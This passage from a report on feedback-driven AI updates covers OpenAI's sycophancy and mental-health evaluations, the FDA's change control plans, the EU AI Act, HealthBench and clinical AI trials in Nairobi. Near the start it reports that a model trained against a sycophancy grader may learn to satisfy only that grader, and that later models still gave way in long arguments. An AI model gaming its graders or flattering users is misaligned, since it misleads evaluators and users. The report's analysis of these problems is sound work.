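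The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced the test results, the model could have learned to avoid only what that grader scores as sycophantic. The later models that Tang and colleagues tested still often gave way in long arguments.

OpenAI has also published more about smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares ChatGPT's default model from August 2025 with an updated version launched on 3 October. The addendum adds tests of emotional reliance, which the company had said in May was being researched but wasn't yet part of the release process. The August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6 had their own safety document.

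Offline testing has changed too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, the company piloted a check on recent conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. It removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final answer to each conversation, and labelled the answers automatically. With this method, the company can estimate how often a problem will occur in ordinary use before any user sees the new model, which it can't do with a set of difficult prompts.

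OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* that the estimates were imperfect, partly because what people ask changes over time. Another limitation is that the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. If the new model would have taken the woman's side from her first message, a test that replaces only the last answer won't show how the conversation would have gone.

It is much harder to tell whether bad behaviour now blocks a launch. A published sycophancy score shows that OpenAI measured the problem, but not what score would have stopped the release or who could have stopped it. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much weight the company gives to testers' doubts and long-term satisfaction. They could judge these promises better if OpenAI published its thresholds before testing or described an update it held back.

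### Agreeing on the changes in advance

Makers of some medical software do have to set such thresholds beforehand if they want permission to keep updating it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a later change to the software can require another application. A manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to seek approval for a set of future changes when it first applies.

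In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan contain three things:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The methods for developing, validating and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. A change can still require a new application, and the guidance explains when (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

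Suppose a program looks for signs of skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on pictures that dermatologists have labelled. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it found at least 92% of the cancers in a separate test set and did no more than 2 percentage points worse on any skin tone. It could not release a version that found 91%, even if doctors liked using it. The plan would not cover training the program to recommend treatments.

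The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, but a manufacturer that wants the FDA to accept its plan has good reason to follow it.

A plan like this would have made OpenAI's decision in April 2025 simpler, because the company would have defined failure beforehand and couldn't have let favorable A/B test results override that definition. The plan wouldn't necessarily have included a test for sycophancy, although an outside reviewer might have asked for one.

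### What the EU requires of systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for certain purposes in employment, education and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, though the term can also refer to the whole cycle of release, judgment and retraining. For example, if a hiring system favours men, an employer may hire more men, and the next version may learn from those hires that men make better candidates. The article also requires protection, where appropriate, against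 attacks that manipulate the training data, which could include coordinated false ratings.

After any "substantial modification", Article 43 requires a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains that changes a system learns after release don't count as substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and assessed them in the original conformity assessment. This is similar to the FDA's change plan. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

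It isn't always obvious when retraining goes too far. CERRE gives the example of an employer that regularly retrains its applicant-ranking system on the latest twelve months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups.

Another of CERRE's examples involves several systems in one hospital. One estimates the risk of surgery. Its developer retrains it on data from newer patients under an agreed plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A second system, on the wards, uses those risk scores to set how readily it raises an alarm. It may now perform worse, because its developer validated it with the old scores. Each system has passed its own assessment, and nobody has modified the second. As with the GPT-4o update, the combination has to be tested as well as the parts.

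Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after release, throughout a system's lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, according to its *Article 72* page. Developers must check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, so counting satisfied users wouldn't be enough.

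Most of this has little practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment didn't postpone Articles 43 and 72, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so those two articles have little effect until then.

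The rules generally apply to systems on the market before these dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A developer might argue that retraining on new feedback leaves the design unchanged, even if a year of retraining has greatly altered the system's behaviour.

The Act is also unclear about A/B tests. It exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It provides a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for ordinary chatbots. CERRE warns that treating every outside test as a release would heavily burden developers, while too broad an exemption would weaken the law.

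### Which chatbots fall outside these rules

Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on its intended purpose, according to *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day's summary of guidelines that the Commission published in draft that May. So a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT isn't high-risk merely because some people use it for serious matters. Even with the high-risk duties in force, OpenAI wouldn't have needed a conformity assessment for an update meant to improve ChatGPT's personality. Articles 15, 43 and 72 wouldn't apply, although the Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models.

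A company that builds a recruiting tool on the same chatbot, to filter and rank applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds the case less clear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. A strict reading of the rules would make many ordinary employers responsible for a high-risk system, while a loose one would exempt the same work because a person typed the request.

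The FDA's guidance likewise covers only AI-enabled medical devices that go through its review. A general chatbot usually isn't such a device, even if users ask it about their symptoms. A company that sells an app to treat depression may therefore need the FDA's agreement before retraining the app on users' feedback. The developer of a general chatbot can retrain it without that agreement, even though some people use it for help with depression.

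## Feedback in medicine and mental-health support

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Their ratings are a poor guide to whether the answers were medically correct. Suppose a man with a cough asks a chatbot which antibiotic to request from his doctor. He gets the drug, recovers within a week and clicks thumbs-up. If a virus caused the cough, the antibiotic did not help, but he has no way to tell.

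Real patients may make the same mistake. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an AI tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Physicians read the notes from a sample of visits and judged whether the medicines were appropriate. Of the patients given inappropriate medicines, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicines they felt they needed.

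The analysis was unplanned, and the two groups may have had different illnesses. Still, a developer who rewarded a model for keeping patients from going elsewhere could easily train it to recommend unnecessary drugs.

The most dangerous mistakes can also occur in conversations that produce hardly any ratings. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If users rated 1% of answers, about one of the answers to those 100 messages would be rated.

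That one rating might also favour the worse response. A user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts may be angry with a chatbot that gently tells him they aren't, and grateful to one that helps him plan his defence. If bad advice harms him weeks later, he may never come back to change his rating.

### Physicians write the marking scheme

Developers can ask clinicians to judge the answers instead. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, turns clinicians' judgment into a reusable test. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the test has 5,000 realistic but invented conversations and 48,562 criteria for grading answers. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries.

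Each conversation has its own rubric. For a user with chest pain, a rubric might give points for telling her to call an ambulance and deduct points for suggesting that she wait until morning. Rubrics suit medicine better than comparing each answer with a single reference answer, because several replies to the same patient can be good.

*MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, uses rubrics for the same reason. A language model drafts the criteria for each case, and physicians point out anything missing, wrongly weighted or unsafe until they have no more changes to suggest. The original doctor's reply is used only for the first draft, so a model being tested can score well without imitating that doctor.

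An LLM judge can then apply the rubrics to any new model's answers. HealthBench used GPT-4.1 as its judge, and OpenAI checked it by having physicians decide whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. OpenAI's own measure, evidently calculated differently, put agreement between physicians at 55–75%, and agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1 in the same range.

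Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They found that the criteria were met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could have been chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

Little of the disagreement came from a few harsh graders. Differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation. The remaining 81.8% came from how particular physicians reacted to particular cases and from momentary slips, which the data can't separate.

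If a prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for a prompt with no uncertainty. The odds were no higher if medicine itself had no settled answer. Test writers could therefore reduce disagreement by adding details such as the patient's age or current medicines, but only slightly, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

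Physicians disagreed more than average about whether an answer handled emergency referrals properly (25.8%) and whether it sought enough context (30.0%). Models have also been unreliable in these areas. The 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that HealthBench scores fell by a third when the test measured worst-case rather than average performance.

### What has changed since HealthBench

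In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which tests models on the kinds of tasks clinicians bring to a chatbot. Physicians wrote the conversations and settled the grading in several stages, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*.

By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for OpenAI. The company says it turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. It also says the feedback "informs" how ChatGPT responds, but does not specify whether training uses the physicians' verdicts as rewards or their corrections as examples to imitate.

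OpenAI also had physicians answer representative health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing the physicians' answers with those of several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users, above the physicians on every criterion. The model was also less likely to miss a warning sign or fail to ask for information it needed.

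This result is striking and far better evidence than users' clicks. But the panel judged written answers, and a physician in a clinic can also examine the patient. OpenAI had also spent years improving its models using physicians' views on what a good answer contains, while the physicians who wrote the competing answers may not have had those criteria in mind.

### Teaching ChatGPT to respond to distress

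OpenAI used clinicians' judgment to train and evaluate its October 2025 update to GPT-5. The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad responses in conversations that showed signs of psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide or self-harm, and conversations in which the user seemed unhealthily attached to ChatGPT. It asked outside experts to review its definitions, then used the guides to teach the model and measure the results.

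More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the work. Some wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts, some rated the safety of answers from different models, and others gave more general advice. OpenAI reported these results:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
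| Answers passing an automated test, August → October GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use, compared with August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | 80% |

These percentages of users are small, but 0.15% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had that April would be 750,000 people.

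The automated scores improved the most, but they are the weakest evidence, because OpenAI based both the training and the test on the same guides. The company also chose test conversations likely to draw bad answers from its models. A test built around an old model's failures tends to make a new model with different weaknesses look better than it is.

The clinicians' ratings are more convincing. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found large improvements in all three areas. But for every 100 undesired answers GPT-4o gave in these difficult conversations, the new model still gave between 48 and 61. It is unclear how much of the gap between these results and the automated ones comes from the graders, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5.

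Clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. If a developer trained a model on one clinician's verdicts, a second clinician would have disagreed with about a quarter of them. Platformer points out that there is little agreement even on what a chatbot should do when someone expresses thoughts of self-harm. Giving a crisis line number seems better than nothing, but the user can easily ignore it.

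### Keeping the improvement

The next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model in offline tests on mental health and emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). It still did better than the August model on both.

OpenAI also measured real conversations during its A/B tests of GPT-5.1. The results suggested that the model did slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance. But bad answers in such conversations were so rare, and the A/B tests so small, that neither result was statistically reliable. OpenAI launched the model and continued measuring. It later reported that the model's successor, GPT-5.2, did better in the offline tests for mental health, emotional reliance, and self-harm.

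In May 2026 the company addressed warning signs spread over several conversations. A user might describe feeling hopeless on Monday and ask an apparently ordinary question about medicines on Thursday. A separate model now writes short notes about serious risks, and ChatGPT can consult the notes for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create them and how long to use them.

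OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses became 39% more common in difficult multi-conversation tests involving suicide or self-harm. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes, which suggests that the notes did not make ordinary answers noticeably worse. An A/B test of ordinary users' preferences would therefore have given OpenAI no reason to add them.

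Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5 using the test on past conversations that it had piloted for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. By the sample-size formula in the discussion of rare harms, reliably detecting this change takes about 390,000 conversations with each version, far more than clinicians could read. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for testing several categories, so the improvement could be due to chance.

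### An AI tool in Nairobi's clinics

At Penda Health, the feedback came from clinicians as they saw patients. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Each time an officer finishes part of a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the record to GPT-4o. The model returns a green light, a yellow warning that the officer can choose to open, or a red alert that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she makes the final decision.

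In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half its officers in 15 clinics. They rated 12.5% of its responses (19,493 of 155,450), a far higher share than chatbot users usually rate. Of those ratings, 94.5% were thumbs-up.

Yet at first, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as officers without it, whose alerts Penda recorded but didn't show. The thumbs-up ratings gave little indication that the tool was barely changing what officers did.

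Penda learned more by watching the officers work and talking to them. Staff who shadowed them found that the system slowed down when many people used it at once, so advice often came too late. Engineers rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. After surveys and group discussions, Penda also changed the prompts and alert thresholds so that the tool stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't have.

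The feedback changed GPT-4o's instructions and the software around it, but not the model itself. A clinic network can make such changes with far less data than retraining would need.

Penda then coached the officers and showed each of them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20%, but stayed around 40% for officers without the tool. The coaching and comparisons could have encouraged officers to write fuller notes without treating patients any differently, because a fuller note can sometimes turn a red light green.

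To assess care, 108 physicians reviewed notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Physicians reading the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error (kappa 0.22–0.29), but random disagreement between blinded raters would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

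A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones. Some apparent errors in the other group may have been good care that the officers didn't record. GPT-4.1 also graded the notes and found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians found 12.7%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers who had worked with one language model might have learned to write notes that another would rate highly. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were among the authors.

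Patients reported no clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, reports a later randomised trial that used patients' outcomes as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

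Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, though it could have missed a small one. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events such as deaths.

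However, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, but patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Patients never saw the tool, and few could have judged whether a treatment plan was right.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases. The experts considered 71.6% of officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified, so the effect on patients may have been small partly because good advice often went unused. Unlike Penda in the earlier study, the researchers didn't add incentives to use it.

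Averages can also hide cases in which the tool mattered greatly. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credited the tool and said she would have missed the problem on any other day. The specialist's diagnosis is much better evidence than a thumbs-up from Njeri, but to learn from it, a developer would have to link the original alert to the specialist's records.

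Canvas Medical used feedback from clinicians to improve Hyperscribe, its AI documentation software. It also paid for clinicians to write rubrics for evaluating such software, as *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes. This feedback concerns the quality of records, which may or may not affect patients' health.

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations during their daily work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. OpenAI doesn't train on conversations with the released product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*. This protects confidential information but also excludes clinicians' questions and corrections from training.

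### When prevented harm looks like a false alarm

A medical AI system that changes patients' treatment also changes their outcomes. This makes outcomes harder to use as training data, even though they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose a hospital's model warns that 100 patients are about to go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Without treatment, 80 of them would. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 50 of those cases, so only 30 patients go into shock.

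The hospital's records now show 30 cases of shock among 100 alerts, so the alerts look only 30% accurate, although they were right 80% of the time. Treatment prevented shock in 50 of the 70 patients who stayed well, and the other 20 were never in danger, but the records don't show which patients were in which group.

Now suppose the hospital retrains the model on these records and has it raise an alert whenever the predicted risk is above 50%. If each version learns only from the patients of the version before, this happens:

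| Version | Predicted risk for these patients | Alert? | Cases of shock per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | Yes | 30 |
| Second | 30% | No | 80 |
| Third | 80% | Yes | 30 |

The second version learns that such patients are fairly safe, which was true only because the first version kept warning about them. Another 50 patients then go into shock before the third version learns to warn about such patients again.

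Keeping the old data only delays the problem. If the second version were trained equally on patients from before and after the first version was introduced, it would predict a risk of 55% and keep raising alerts. Adding patients treated while the second version was in use would lower the average to 47%, and the third version would stop raising alerts.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model becoming a victim of its own success. It also describes the reverse, a self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a model that helps decide which patients with failing lungs should get ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

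The model predicts that a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose chance is at least 10%, so he doesn't get it and dies. The same happens to others like him. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Even if better ECMO machines could now save them, the data would never show it because none of them receive ECMO.

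The model appears less accurate in the first case because it saved people, and more accurate in the second because it contributed to deaths. Accuracy after release therefore can't show whether a model is helping patients. Both cases are hypothetical, so they explain how the problem arises but not how common it is in hospitals. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating on such data may remove useful signals, and calls for new methods to prevent this. Many hospitals may not have encountered the problem yet, since the systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found signs that models in use often lacked any plan for updating.

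Language models can have this problem too. When an officer at Penda accepts a red alert and changes the prescription, the final record contains no mistake. A developer who trained a model to predict which final records contained errors would count the alert as a false alarm. Likewise, if a chatbot persuades a suicidal user to call a friend and the next day's conversation is cheerful, the chatbot's concern on the first day may look excessive. To avoid this, the developer has to keep a record of the original draft or message, the advice, and what the person did next.

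### Recording treatment and keeping a comparison group

One remedy is to record who received treatment and train the model to predict outcomes with and without it. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. In the septic shock example, the model would predict an 80% risk for the patients if untreated and a 30% risk if treated, and the hospital would base alerts on the untreated risk.

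Doctors don't choose whom to treat at random. Suppose a treatment halves everyone's risk, and doctors give it to 80 of 100 severely ill patients but only 20 of 100 mildly ill ones.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 36 of 80 have the event (45%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Mildly ill | 3 of 20 (15%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 39 of 100 (39%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Comparing patients of the same severity shows that the treatment halves the risk, though it looks almost useless when all patients are compared together. Comparing by severity is possible only if the hospital recorded it. A doctor may have treated a patient who looked grey, and nobody wrote down that reason. If doctors treat every patient who triggers an alert, there are no untreated patients to compare them with.

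A randomised comparison avoids both difficulties. The hospital could run the model for everyone but show its alerts to only some doctors, as Penda did. If 100 hidden alerts precede 80 cases of shock and 100 visible ones precede 30, the hospital knows both how accurate the alerts are and how much harm they prevent. The records of patients whose alerts were hidden are also suitable for retraining, because the model hasn't influenced their treatment.

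But hiding those 100 alerts also denied 50 patients a chance to avoid shock. In Penda's first study, a young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat died after seeing an officer without the tool. AI Consult had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but they were hidden from that officer. An infant in the AI group also died despite red alerts, which the officer may not have seen. Reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if officers had used the tool correctly.

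The comparison was still reasonable because nobody knew whether the alerts would help patients overall, and the later trial left that uncertain. Such a comparison is much harder to justify once a benefit is clear. Balcarcel and colleagues note that these trials can be unethical, slow and expensive, and that a model may be out of date before its trial ends.

A hospital could limit the risk to patients by hiding only a small share of alerts. With 100 hidden alerts, it could estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about 8 percentage points, however many alerts it showed. It could also introduce a tool at a few clinics at a time, in random order, and use the clinics still waiting as the comparison group. Once every clinic had the tool, though, any retraining would again depend on outcomes the tool had influenced.
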